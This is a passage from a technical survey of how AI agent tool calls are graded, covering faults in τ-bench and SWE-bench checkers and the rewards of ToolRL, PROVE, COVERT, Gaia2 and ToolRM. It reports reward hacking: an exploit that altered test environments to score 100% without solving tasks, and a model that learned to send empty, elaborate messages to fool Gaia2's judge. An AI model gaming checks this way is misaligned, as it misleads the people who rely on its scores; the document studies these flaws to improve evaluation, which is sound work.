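*Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton University's agent leaderboard, reports that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems in the grading or the task description. Another page, *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps the other 26 and describes the faults. Some reference solutions contained values of the wrong type or the wrong passenger's details. Others cancelled flights that the policy did not allow the agent to cancel, and some tasks included requests to change flights on dates that had already passed.

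Many tasks were also too easy to pass. Daniel Kang's essay *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that an agent doing nothing passed 38% of τ-bench tasks. When the correct response is to refuse a request, the reference solution leaves the state unchanged, so an agent that never replies passes too.

The simulated customer can also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues found that it made errors in 40% of retail conversations, and critical errors in 12%. In the telecom domain, where tools constrain what the customer can do, the rates were 16% and 6%. If the customer gives the wrong information, the agent can leave the database in the wrong state even if it made no mistake itself.

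A checker can reject a defensible answer even when its reference agrees with the policy. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, examined the airline and retail policies for passages that allow more than one reading, then inspected failed attempts by three models. Seven of the 50 airline tasks depended on such a passage. One clause lets the agent offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". An agent may conclude that it has to change the booking before it can offer the certificate, but the original references were based on the assumption that it does not.

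In one attempt at such a task, GPT-5 changed the flights and then issued a $150 certificate, the amount in the reference. The evaluator found every reference action in the trace, but the attempt scored zero because the reference database had no flight change. None of the 12 attempts at this task passed.

In another task, the reference upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. Each of the three models once made both changes in a single call, and all three attempts scored zero, although Cao describes the final state as the same. They may have failed because the database also recorded the separate payments. If so, the state check had the same problem as reference traces, because the score depended on how the agent reached the result.

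Models passed 37% of attempts on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. This gap overstates the effect of the ambiguity, because Cao looked for affected tasks among those with at least one failed attempt. Leaving out the seven tasks raised GPT-5's total score from 60.0% to 64.5%, but the other two models gained less than one point each.

The retail policy had two ambiguous passages, but neither affected a task because the endpoints prevented the disputed actions. The retail tools contain 32 checks on what the agent may do, compared with 18 in the airline tools, and most changes to a retail order give it a status that blocks further changes. Cao suggests that simple policies are easier to enforce this way, although two domains are too few to separate the effects of a simple policy and strict tools. If this explanation is right, a reliable state check depends partly on rules that someone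 has written into each endpoint.

### Faulty tests after expert review

Programming benchmarks show how much review hand-written checks can need. In SWE-bench, a model writes a patch for a real software problem, and tests attached to the original fix decide whether the patch works. Zhang and colleagues recount that 93 developers screened 1,699 of these tasks for OpenAI. The reviewers flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening discarded 68.3% overall. OpenAI drew the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, released in August 2024, from the remainder.

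A year later, 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified still had tests that accepted wrong patches. Researchers found them with a tool called UTBoost. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) explains that UTBoost adds new tests and corrects how the benchmark reads test results. Kang reports that stronger tests changed the ranking of 24% of the agents on SWE-bench Verified.

False rejections had survived the screening too. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. According to the research organisation Epoch AI (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, even if every unaudited problem is sound. OpenAI returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. SWE-bench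 Pro, a newer benchmark, has also had outside audits and repairs, and its second version appeared in September.

Newer hand-written checkers have similar gaps. Zhang and colleagues examined DeepSWE, whose tests they consider the strongest they looked at, by removing one block of changes at a time from each task's correct patch. In 36 of 106 tasks, at least one of these incomplete patches still got full marks. They also confirmed faults in 27 of 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work. One of its checkers compared five totals in a set of transactions but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks even when every transaction was assigned to "unknown customer".

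A checker is also unsafe if the agent can alter it. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, without solving anything. The tests ran in an environment that the agent or its patch could modify, and the benchmarks used the output without verifying it. A state check has the same weakness if the agent can bypass the service's endpoints and reach the database or the scoring code directly.

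### What the repairs cost and what they left

People can repair faulty checkers, and the repairs often help. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026) changed 28 tasks. In one, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests required a different query language, Spark SQL. After the changes, several tasks that no model had solved became solvable. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how the maintainers found such faults by comparing task descriptions, recorded attempts and user reports. The process generated a proposed repair for each fault, which people then reviewed. Z.AI, an outside AI company, contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes.

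Repairing τ-bench took longer. The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, appeared in March 2026, 21 months after the original, with corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from an audit by Amazon, and others from Anthropic and volunteers. Future AGI, a software vendor, quotes the project's count of more than 75 task fixes. Cao compared the files and found changes to 29 of the 50 airline tasks. With a new banking domain, the benchmark now has 375 tasks, according to Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026). The 2024 repository carries a warning that its tasks are out of date.

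Zhang and colleagues audited the airline and banking tasks after these repairs. For each of the 146 tasks, they ran the reference actions, an attempt that did nothing, and near-misses that omitted one step or changed one argument slightly. They also ran correct attempts with harmless additions, such as an extra read.

| Result of the audit | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The checker handled every attempt correctly | 89 |
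| The checker rejected doing nothing but accepted at least one near-miss | 33 |
| Doing nothing passed the database check | 24 |

On the 33 tasks in the middle row, the checker caught only 53% of the near-misses on average. Of the 24 tasks in the last row, all from the airline domain, 23 gave full marks for doing nothing. These tasks still have some use in training, because they penalize an agent that makes a forbidden change. But they give the same reward to an agent that explains the refusal and one that ends the conversation immediately. The audit found no false rejections, but its test for them, an attempt with an extra read, could not reveal the kind of policy disagreement Cao describes.

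Some repairs may have replaced false rejections with false acceptances. In the two tasks about certificates for delayed flights, Sierra had the customer refuse any change to the booking and removed the certificate from the reference. Both readings of the policy now lead to the same answer. But the reference no longer changes the database, so an agent that does nothing should pass that part of the check.

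Sierra repaired the tasks but left both policy documents unchanged, so a new task that uses one of the ambiguous passages can cause the same dispute. Cao highlights two tasks about whether a customer with a basic-economy ticket can upgrade the cabin to make the flight changeable. After the repairs, the customer in one task asks for this upgrade and the reference allows it, while the customer in the other refuses any upgrade and the reference leaves the booking unchanged.

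A single rule would produce both answers, so Cao's description of them as contradictory is too strong. Cao proposes such a rule as a fix: the agent should not suggest an upgrade to get around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks for one. Adding it to the policy would cover existing and future tasks, whereas wrong passenger details or a value of the wrong type have to be corrected in each reference.

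## One matching rule for hundreds of tools: ToolRL and PROVE

τ-bench uses one comparison for every endpoint, but it needs a working copy of the service to produce the final state. Comparing the calls themselves avoids that requirement. Each task comes with a reference call, and a single rule compares the model's tool name, argument names and argument values with it. The same code can score a Jira request or a flight booking.

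The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark of tool use, used this idea to test finished models before others used it as a training reward. Its software parses each call into an abstract syntax tree, which represents the structure of the function and its arguments and ignores spacing and punctuation. It then checks function names, required arguments and data types (*APIGen*, 2024) and compares the call with a set of possible answers (*ChatGLM*, 2024). Patil, Mao and colleagues state in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025) that the method easily scales to thousands of functions. The comparison code does scale that way, but every test question still needs its own answers.

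### ToolRL's reward for one flawed call

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, turned the comparison into a reward with partial credit. A format term gives 1 point if the model's output has the required parts in the right order, and 0 otherwise. A correctness term runs from −3 to 3 and combines three scores:

- Tool names: the number of names that appear in both the model's calls and the reference, divided by the number that appear in either.
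- Argument names: the same ratio for the arguments of each reference call, added up over the calls.
- Argument values: the number of reference arguments for which the model gave exactly the same value.

If *M* is the sum of these scores and *S* is the highest possible sum, then

R_correct = 6 × M / S − 3, where S = 1 + (number of reference calls) + (number of reference arguments).

When the model makes several calls, the software pairs them with the reference calls in whatever way gives the highest *M*.

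In the earlier Jira sub-task example, we can treat the five fields of `create_issue` as five separate arguments. Suppose the model chooses the right tool but leaves out the summary and names the wrong assignee.

| Part of the reward | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool names | 1 shared name out of 1 | 1.0 |
| Argument names | 4 shared names out of 5 | 0.8 |
| Argument values | Project, parent and issue type match | 3.0 |
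| Sum *M*, out of *S* = 7 | 1.0 + 0.8 + 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Correctness | 6 × 4.8 / 7 − 3 | 1.11 |
| Total with the format point | 1.11 + 1 | 2.11 |

A perfect call earns 4. In Jira's real format, however, all five values sit inside a single argument called `fields`. The printed formula compares only whole arguments, so it would give this call 2.00, the same as a call with all five nested values wrong. The rule would have to compare the values inside nested objects to give partial credit on such an API.

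### What partial credit added

Qian and colleagues trained four models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 4,000 examples from three existing datasets. One dataset uses random tool and argument names, so the models have to rely on the descriptions. The researchers split longer conversations into single steps and put the earlier messages and tool responses in the prompt. Each step has its own reference, and computing the reward doesn't require a working tool.

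On BFCL, the largest model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 42.0% to 58.4%. Fine-tuning it on the same 4,000 examples lowered its score to 36.5%. Llama-3.2-3B, however, reached 44% with either method. Multi-turn tasks remained hard. After training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 18.1% of them, and the other three models solved less than 4%.

The study also tested the plain reward that Vissa and colleagues did not try in their Jira work. That reward's correctness term gives credit only if every call matches the reference exactly.

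| Model | Untrained | Exact match only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 51.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 36.0% | 44.1% |

The all-or-nothing reward still produced most of the improvement. The smallest model lost accuracy mainly in two categories, falling from 56% to 12% on questions where no tool fits and from 61% to 41% on BFCL's "live" questions. It lost less than 2 points on the "non-live" syntax-tree questions. Partial credit therefore helped, but these models could learn to form correct calls without it.

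Other researchers use the stricter version. A baseline in *SpaceTools* (2025) rewards only calls that exactly match references taken from traces by Anthropic's Claude. According to *MATCH* (2026), Tool-N1 also uses a binary reward, while Tool-Zero changes the strictness of the comparison during training.

### How PROVE produces its references

PROVE, the training framework in *Synthesize and Reward*, applies a general rule to a larger set of tools. IBM researchers built 20 simulated services, with 343 tools in total, for areas such as banking, email and issue tracking. Each service runs as a Model Context Protocol server, which gives models a standard way to find and call tools. The servers keep state, so a transfer changes an account balance, and each rollout has its own isolated copy of that state.

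Language models and programs generate the tasks and their references in five steps:

1. A model examines every pair of tools on a server and decides whether one needs the other's output or has to run after it. A program then extracts chains of two to five tools from these dependencies.
2. A program calls the server's read-only tools to collect real names, ids and values, so that the requests refer to records that exist.
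3. A teacher model, Gemma-4-31B-it, writes a user request based on a chain and carries it out on the live server, over two or three turns. In 40% of cases the request omits required values or gives only minimal information.
4. The pipeline makes some tasks harder. It adds three to eight unrelated tools to 40% of them, and in 30% it removes the lists of allowed values from the schemas.
5. A program replays each conversation on a freshly reset server and discards it if the error rate exceeds 30%. It also removes near-duplicates.

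The pipeline produced 10,895 conversations and another 1,500 in which the model has to ask for clarification or decline. The researchers added 1,122 examples from public datasets in which the right response is to call no tool, for a total of 13,517.

People built the services but wrote no references by hand. The teacher model determines what counts as correct, and the replay tests only whether its calls run. If the teacher assigned a sub-task to the wrong colleague, the call would run without an error and the mistake would become the reference. The reward would then favour models that repeated it. *Synthesize and Reward* reports no human check of how often this happens.

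The work in the first step also grows quickly with the size of a service. The 20 servers have 3,214 pairs of tools, but a single service with 343 tools would have 58,653. The model has to classify the pairs only once per service, so this adds computation rather than recurring human work.

### The weights of the five reward terms

The reward adds five terms, and for most tasks a perfect score is 1.30.

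| Term | Weight | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.50 | Whether each call names a real tool, has the required arguments and runs |
| Coverage | 0.50 | Share of reference steps completed in an acceptable order |
| Tool names | 0.20 | Share of the model's calls that use a tool from the reference |
| Argument values | 0.10 | Share of reference values reproduced in the matching calls |
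| Excess calls | 0.15 | Deduction for calls beyond the budget |

A task can have several valid call sequences, and the coverage term handles those that differ only in order. A step earns credit only if the steps it depends on came earlier, so four independent calls earn full coverage in any of their 24 possible orders.

To count as a match, a call must use the right tool and include every argument name in the reference. Argument values affect only the argument-value term, not coverage. In a task with one reference call and five arguments, a wrong assignee lowers the reward by 0.02 out of 1.30. That can still be enough to guide learning in an otherwise tied group, but in a mixed group larger differences will outweigh it.

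The deduction for excess calls is also small. A model that makes twelve calls where the budget is six loses 0.075. If the correct response is to call no tool, the reward is 1 for no calls and 0 otherwise.

### PROVE's results and ablations

The researchers trained four models with the same reward and compared each with its untrained version on three benchmarks. T-Eval scores skills such as planning and retrieval separately.

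| Model | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 → 29.0 | 25.0 → 28.6 | 76.7 → 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 → 26.9 | 25.8 → 29.3 | 78.8 → 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 → 16.8 | 15.0 → 21.8 | 66.9 → 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 → 33.5 | 24.9 → 31.3 | 73.5 → 77.9 |

The τ²-Bench gains are the most informative because that benchmark does not use PROVE's matching rule. They suggest that the models learned more than how to satisfy their training reward, which the Atlassian study could not show. The evidence is weaker for Qwen3-8B because its reward hardly changed during training, so it is unclear what produced its gains.

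Fine-tuning on the same data did worse than PROVE in 11 of 12 comparisons. On τ²-Bench, it left three models below their untrained scores, including Qwen3-8B, which fell from 25.8 to 11.5. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on BFCL Multi-Turn, where fine-tuning scored 22.5 and PROVE scored 16.8.

The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B with one part of the reward removed or changed at a time.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-Bench | T-Eval |
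|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Without validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| Without coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| Without the excess-call penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Without tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| Without argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| No allowance for extra calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

Argument values have the lowest weight, but without them in the reward, the model scored slightly worse on τ²-Bench than before training. On BFCL Multi-Turn, the model scored worse with a penalty that allowed no extra calls than with no penalty.

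These differences may not be reliable. When the researchers replaced the teacher with Qwen3-32B, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 22.6 on BFCL Multi-Turn instead of 29.0, and they described the results as within noise. If a 6.4-point gap can be noise, nearly every difference in the ablation table could be too.

### Correct attempts that lose points

ToolRL and PROVE give scores instead of a yes or no, so a false rejection here means a correct attempt that scores below other attempts. The table below applies the published formulas to the Jira request, using the single create call and its five arguments as the reference. ToolRL scores one step at a time, so its column covers only the model's first step. The model makes the duplicate and deletion calls in the same step as the correct call.

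| Attempt | Correct? | ToolRL (maximum 4.00) | PROVE (maximum 1.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same call as the reference | Yes | 4.00 | 1.30 |
| Parent given by numeric id | Yes | 3.14 | 1.28 |
| Optional priority added at its default | Yes | 3.86 | 1.30 |
| Sub-task created first, assigned in a second call | Yes | 2.97 | 0.60 |
| ABC-123 read before the create call | Yes | −2.00 | 1.20 |
| Wrong assignee | No | 3.14 | 1.28 |
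| Sub-task created twice | No | 4.00 | 1.30 |
| Correct call plus deletion of another issue | No | 3.57 | 1.20 |

Both rules falsely reject equivalent values. The numeric id gets the same score as the wrong assignee because the comparison checks only whether the values differ. A sensible title in different words would also get that score.

Alternative sequences of calls score worse. Creating the sub-task and assigning it in a separate call satisfies the user but scores lower than assigning it to the wrong person. PROVE penalizes a harmless read that is missing from the reference as heavily as an unwanted deletion. ToolRL gives that read close to the lowest possible score because the reference has a different call at that step.

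The rules also miss serious errors. ToolRL's formula doesn't penalize a duplicate call because it compares sets of tool names and scores only the best pairing. PROVE penalizes excess calls, but it allows two calls for a one-call task, so a single duplicate doesn't trigger the penalty.

Developers can reduce some of these errors without writing code for each endpoint. For example, they could list both ways of identifying the parent in BFCL's set of possible answers. *UniACE* (2026) includes a version of the BFCL rules, written as instructions for a judge, that permits some conversions between text and numbers and makes an exception for clearly optional arguments. *Reasoning through Exploration* (2025) describes a stricter matching rule that requires lists to be in the same order, so two labels in reverse order would fail.

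*CallNavi, A Challenge and Empirical Study on LLM Function Calling and Routing* (2025) uses placeholders for free-text arguments in the reference and excludes those arguments from the strict comparison. Neither ToolRL nor PROVE adds a judge for free text or a state check for alternative routes, and neither study measured how often correct attempts lost points.

### COVERT's reuse of references

If producing references takes the most work, each one can be reused for several tasks. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with a pipeline called COVERT. It first generates simple tasks, each with one available tool and a stored call and answer. Programs check the format and schema, and a model judges whether the call suits the request.

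COVERT then makes the task harder without changing the correct call. If the stored call is `get_stock_price(TSLA)`, the pipeline can describe the company without naming it, add similar tools that don't help, surround the price with irrelevant log text, or change the format of the response. The stored call and answer should remain correct, so a program can still score the attempt. The comparison ignores argument order and converts types, which would have prevented the error in the Jira ticket reward.

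Two other changes alter what the model should say. In one, the tool returns an error or incorrect content, and the model should report the problem. In the other, the request fits no tool, needs no tool or lacks a required value. A small judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores these cases by checking whether the response shows the one behaviour the task is meant to test. Xu and colleagues have not yet compared its judgements with human ones.

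Even when the reference is kept, it may no longer be the only correct answer. One published example describes a blog category as "the preparation and consumption of nourishment", and the stored value is "food". A model that wrote "cooking" would fail an exact comparison. In the same example, the tool returns a maintenance log with no content plan, yet the stored answer describes a 12-week calendar with 36 posts. If training used that answer as the reference, it would penalize a model for reporting that it had received no plan.

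COVERT is also stricter than PROVE about alternative sequences. Its simulated environment returns the stored response for the expected call and a generic error for an incorrect one, so even a harmless extra read may appear to fail.

Training on these tasks raised the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 from 56.5% to 59.9% on BFCL and from 53.0% to 59.3% on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. Accuracy improved most on BFCL questions that no tool could answer, where the changes were most relevant, rising from 69.3% to 81.2%. Multi-turn accuracy fell slightly, from 15.6% to 14.9%. Xu and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to their environment, which does not simulate closely linked state changes over many turns.

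### The largest tool set with training gains

PROVE's 343 tools are the largest number for which any of these three studies shows training gains, though Qian and colleagues and Xu and colleagues don't say how many tools their training data contained. But PROVE did not train on a single large API. Its biggest server, a simulated file system, has only 40 tools. Up to eight unrelated tools were added, so a model probably never had to choose among more than 48.

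A developer may not need training tasks for every endpoint. The tools in COVERT's training data differ in schema and domain from those in the benchmarks, but the models still improved on most single-turn categories. None of the three studies tested this directly by training a model on some endpoints of a service with several hundred and measuring its performance on the rest.

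## Exact checks combined with a model's judgment: the Gaia2 verifier

ToolRL and PROVE compare every argument exactly, so a sensible title that is worded differently from the reference counts as a mistake. Gaia2, a benchmark from Meta, also compares the model's calls with a reference but leaves free-text arguments to a judge. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) presents the verifier as both a reward for reinforcement learning and a way to grade finished models.

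The tasks take place on a simulated smartphone with 101 tools and 12 apps, such as email, chat and calendar. People wrote 800 tasks and a reference for each. The verifier gives only a pass or a fail.

### How the verifier pairs calls with the reference

The reference lists the smallest set of write actions that completes the task. A write action is a call that changes data in an app, and a message to the user counts as one. The verifier ignores calls that only read data, because an agent can find the same information in many ways. It then works in four steps:

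1. It counts how often the agent called each write tool. If the counts differ from the reference, the attempt fails. Meta's *Judge System for Scenario Validation*, the documentation of the code, lists one exception: by default, the agent may send the user one extra message.
2. It sorts the reference actions so that each comes after the actions it depends on.
3. For each reference action, it looks for an unpaired call to the same tool with matching arguments. As in PROVE, the call must come after the calls it depends on, while independent calls can come in any order.
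4. It passes the attempt if every reference action has a partner.

Some tasks also specify a time, for example by asking the agent to order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. The verifier measures the delay from the action that the cab order depends on. According to Froger and colleagues, the order may come up to 5 seconds early or 25 seconds late. The default settings in the documentation let it come up to 10 seconds early instead of 5.

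In tasks with several turns, the verifier can check each turn as it ends and start the next one only if it passes. This saves computation on rollouts that have already failed, but the model gets no practice at continuing after a mistake in an earlier turn.

### Which arguments go to the judge

A setting for each tool determines how the verifier compares each argument. When the agent replies to an email, the id of the original message must match exactly. Other programmed comparisons ignore the order of a list or standardize file paths. In Meta's example configuration for a new email, the recipient must match exactly, and the judge checks the subject and body.

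The programmed comparisons run first, so an email to the wrong person fails before the judge runs. The verifier also skips the judge if the agent's text is identical to the reference. Otherwise, the judge receives the user's request, both versions of the arguments and guidelines for that tool. It answers several narrow questions, such as whether the two texts have the same content and whether the email has the right signature. A separate check rejects leftover placeholders such as "[Your Name]", and the tool call has to pass every check.

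In an invented example, a user named Lena asks the agent to email Tom Weber that Thursday's review has moved to 2 pm. The reference contains this call, followed by a short confirmation to Lena:

```
send_email(
  recipient = "tom.weber@example.com",
  subject   = "Thursday's review",
  body      = "Hi Tom, the review on Thursday is now at 2 pm. Best, Lena"
)
```

| Attempt | Check that decides | Result |
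|---|---|---|
| Searches the contacts, then writes "We're starting at 14:00 on Thursday instead" and signs as Lena | Judge | Pass, if the judge sees that the content is the same |
| Sends the reference text to Tom Becker | Exact match on the recipient | Fail |
| Writes to Tom Weber but gives the time as 3 pm | Judge | Fail, if the judge notices |
| Sends the correct email twice | Number of calls | Fail |
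| Emails Tom Becker by mistake, then Tom Weber | Number of calls | Fail |
| Sends the right text in a chat message | Number of calls | Fail |

The same rules would correct several of the errors that ToolRL and PROVE make on the Jira sub-task. Reading ABC-123 first would not be penalized, creating the sub-task twice would fail, and a judge could accept a different title. But creating the sub-task in one call and assigning it in another would still fail, because the reference has only one write. Using the parent's numeric id would also fail unless someone wrote a comparison that recognizes both forms.

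### One correct set of writes per task

Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier assumes there are no equivalent write actions. The simulated phone has two messaging apps, and an attempt fails if it uses a different one from the reference. The annotators therefore had to word each request so that only one set of writes would satisfy it. A company that trains on its customers' requests often can't control them in this way.

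The verifier also fails an agent that puts a calendar event in the wrong place and then corrects it, even if the final calendar is right. Froger and colleagues consider this better than a state check, which cannot distinguish such an attempt from one that was right the first time. The distinction matters for an email, since nobody can take back a message to the wrong person. But failing the agent seems too strict for a calendar entry that nobody else has seen. In GRPO, the corrected attempt would get the same negative advantage as one that left the error in place, so the model would have no incentive to correct its mistakes.

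The Gaia2 paper also concludes that checking actions scales better than comparing final states, but it doesn't compare how much work the two methods take. It argues more specifically that people find a sequence of writes easier to read and annotate than a list of differences between two databases.

### Tests of the verifier

The researchers first tested the verifier on altered copies of the reference actions. They knew whether each change kept the attempt correct, so they could check the verdict. In the email example, one copy might reword the body and another might change the recipient. These tests are quick to repeat after every change to the code, but they catch only errors the researchers anticipated, and the altered copies may not resemble what an agent really does. Froger and colleagues don't report how many of the copies the verifier judged correctly.

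The second test used 450 traces from agents running on various models. People had labelled each trace as a success or a failure. For comparison, the researchers also gave the whole verification task to a judge model, with a prompt containing the agent's actions, the reference actions and the criteria for order, timing and arguments. Both methods used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Method | Agreement with labels | Precision | Recall |
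|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Gaia2 verifier | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

Precision is the share of accepted traces that are correct, and recall is the share of correct traces that the method accepts. Nearly half of the traces the judge alone accepted were therefore wrong. The published figures imply that about 140 of the 450 traces were correct and 310 were wrong. On that estimate, the judge accepted about 100 wrong traces, while the verifier accepted one or two. The judge rejected about 24 correct traces, and the verifier rejected about 7. Cohen's kappa would be roughly 0.43 for the judge and 0.95 for the verifier.

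The judge did this badly even though it was given the reference. The team warns in conference slides on *Gaia2* that a judge given the full log of a long conversation often accepts wrong attempts. The verifier replaces part of the judging with programmed checks and divides the rest into small questions, each about one call. The comparison tests both changes together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from each.

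The result depends less on the choice of model. With Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the judge, the verifier had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.89. It rejected about twice as many correct attempts as it did with Llama, possibly because the researchers had tuned the prompts for Llama.

The recall figure may miss some false rejections, because the labels record the verdict that the verifier was expected to give. If the annotators applied the verifier's assumption that only one set of writes is correct, they would have labelled a reasonable message in the other app as a failure, and the verifier's rejection of it would have counted as correct.

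### An exploit that appeared during training

A model trained with an early version of the verifier as its reward learned to exploit the judge. This happened in search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live. The agent can read any amount of data, but the reference contains only one write, the message with the answer. The programmed checks can confirm little more than that the agent sent a message, so almost all of the reward depends on the judge.

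The model learned to send elaborate messages that the judge accepted even though they contained no useful information. To stop this, the researchers added a check on the style of the message, which is the same for every task. *ARE* (Andrews, Benhalloum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the platform behind Gaia2, calls this a check for "global sanity". In follow-up experiments, the check stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking.

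The published account doesn't give the length of those experiments or the number of good messages the new check rejected. The check also relies on an LLM judge, so further training could teach the agent to exploit it. Froger and colleagues don't report any gains from training with the verifier, so its value as a reward is less certain than its accuracy as a grader.

Neither test of the verifier was likely to reveal this exploit. The altered references covered only expected errors, and the labelled traces came from agents attempting the benchmark, which would rarely or never send such messages. Training can make these messages common, because GRPO can reinforce an empty message once the judge accepts it. A precision of 0.99 on ordinary traces is therefore weak evidence of the verifier's precision after several hundred training steps.

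The exploit also depended on the judged part of the reward, because the text a judge reads can affect its verdict. An exact comparison of email addresses is unaffected by the wording of the email's body. Exact checks can still leave gaps, as the Atlassian rewards did, but a model has less to exploit when a task's result is mainly ids, dates and amounts than when it is a paragraph.

Andrews and colleagues instead state that judges with written criteria work well for tasks that only read data but scale poorly for tasks with many writes, which are prone to reward hacking. They give no figures for this, and the one exploit they describe arose in tasks that consist almost entirely of reading. As a remedy, they propose giving the verifier better tools or more computing power than the agent.

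The software also includes a version without a judge. To check a message about a meeting, someone could write a rule that requires the words "meeting" and "2pm". That rule would reject a message that says "14:00" and accept "the meeting is no longer at 2pm". Each rule must also be written for one reference action, so removing the judge means writing more rules for every task.

### What each new tool and task requires

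After building a simulated tool, the developer has to mark it as read or write. A write tool also needs a comparison for each argument, a list of questions for the judge and any special guidelines. In Meta's example, `send_email` has settings for three arguments and four further checks on the text. The 300-endpoint service in the earlier example could need up to 1,800 argument settings, but most would be choices from an existing list, and read tools need none.

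A program could take some of these settings from the schema, for instance by assigning the date comparison to every date field. However, the schema doesn't always show which text fields need a judge. Jira's schema describes both an account id and a sub-task's title as text, but only the id needs an exact match.

Each task needs a request, the reference writes with their dependencies, and any scheduled events, such as a reply from a friend. Four people worked on each Gaia2 task. The first wrote the request and a solution, two others solved it without seeing that solution, and the fourth checked that the three solutions agreed. That makes 2,400 solutions for 800 tasks. A task that no model solves may be impossible, so the researchers also ran models on the tasks and found several broken ones that the reviewers had missed.

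A graphical editor made annotation about five times faster than manual methods, but neither paper gives the hours per task. References can also be reused. The team made two variants of each of 160 tasks, one with tool failures and irrelevant events and the other with apps replaced by agents. The correct writes stayed the same, so the 320 new tasks needed no new annotation.

Templates can reduce the work further. In one template, the agent has to count the emails, messages or events the user received from a given contact in a given period, and a script computes the correct answer for each combination. The script has to handle cases such as two contacts with the same name. Andrews and colleagues also warn that agents may do well on templated tasks but struggle with natural requests. Writing tasks by hand has become harder too, and their annotators struggled to produce search questions that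 leading models could not already answer.

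## Learned judges of tool-call arguments

ToolRL, PROVE and the Gaia2 verifier all need a reference for every task they score. A learned reward model needs references only during its own training. After that, it scores a call from the request, the conversation and the schemas, so it could score calls to endpoints for which nobody has written a correct answer. The work of writing references would then no longer grow with the number of tasks, provided the model reliably distinguishes correct arguments from incorrect ones.

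### How ToolRM gets its training pairs

*ToolRM* (Agarwal, Abdelaziz et al., 2025), a paper from IBM, trained reward models for tool calls. It started from public datasets that give a request, a set of tools and a correct call, and replaced the names of tools and arguments with random strings so that models could not repeat memorized answers. Eleven open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, then attempted the requests. A program compared each attempt with the correct call, discarded exact matches and kept one wrong call per request. This produced 180,000 pairs of a correct and a wrong call.

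The mistakes come from real models, so nobody has to list them in advance. However, the labels rely on exact comparison, so the program records an equivalent value, such as a numeric id in place of a key, as a mistake.

Each ToolRM is a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5, 7 or 14 billion parameters, whose last layer produces a single number instead of text. Training adjusts the scores to fit the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that the correct call beats the wrong one is

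P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_correct − r_wrong)).

If the correct call scores 2 and the wrong one scores 1, the probability that the correct call is preferred is 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. The scores therefore have no natural pass mark, but they rank answers to the same request, which is enough for GRPO.

### Scores on FC-RewardBench

Agarwal and colleagues built FC-RewardBench from the single-turn questions of BFCL to test reward models. Each of its 1,500 items contains a request, a correct call and a wrong call by one of 25 models. The reward model has to score the correct call higher. In 650 items, the mistake is a wrong argument value, such as 5 players instead of 6. In another 403 it is the wrong function name, and in 245 it is the wrong number of calls.

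General-purpose reward models did poorly on the benchmark. All six large language models used as judges chose the correct call more than 80% of the time, but the 7B and 14B versions of ToolRM beat them. Even the 1.5B version beat gpt-oss-120B, a judge about 80 times its size.

These results probably overstate how well ToolRM judges tool calls. By the published counts, 1,088 of the 1,500 wrong calls came from models that had also produced wrong calls for ToolRM's training data, so ToolRM may have learned to recognize those models' typical mistakes. Many of the mistakes may also be easy to spot, since 687 of the wrong calls came from a single model with half a billion parameters.

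### Performance on unfamiliar tools

A better test is whether ToolRM can choose good calls when the models and tools differ from those in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request and had ToolRM pick one. On five benchmarks outside its training data, this raised Qwen3-0.6B's average accuracy from 39.5% to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.8% that Qwen3-32B achieved with a single answer. None of the errors used to train ToolRM came from Qwen3 or from the xLAM-2 models in the table below.

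| Model that writes the calls | BFCL live questions | BFCL multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 71.4 → 80.0 | 10.3 → 14.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.1 → 83.0 | 26.4 → 31.5 |
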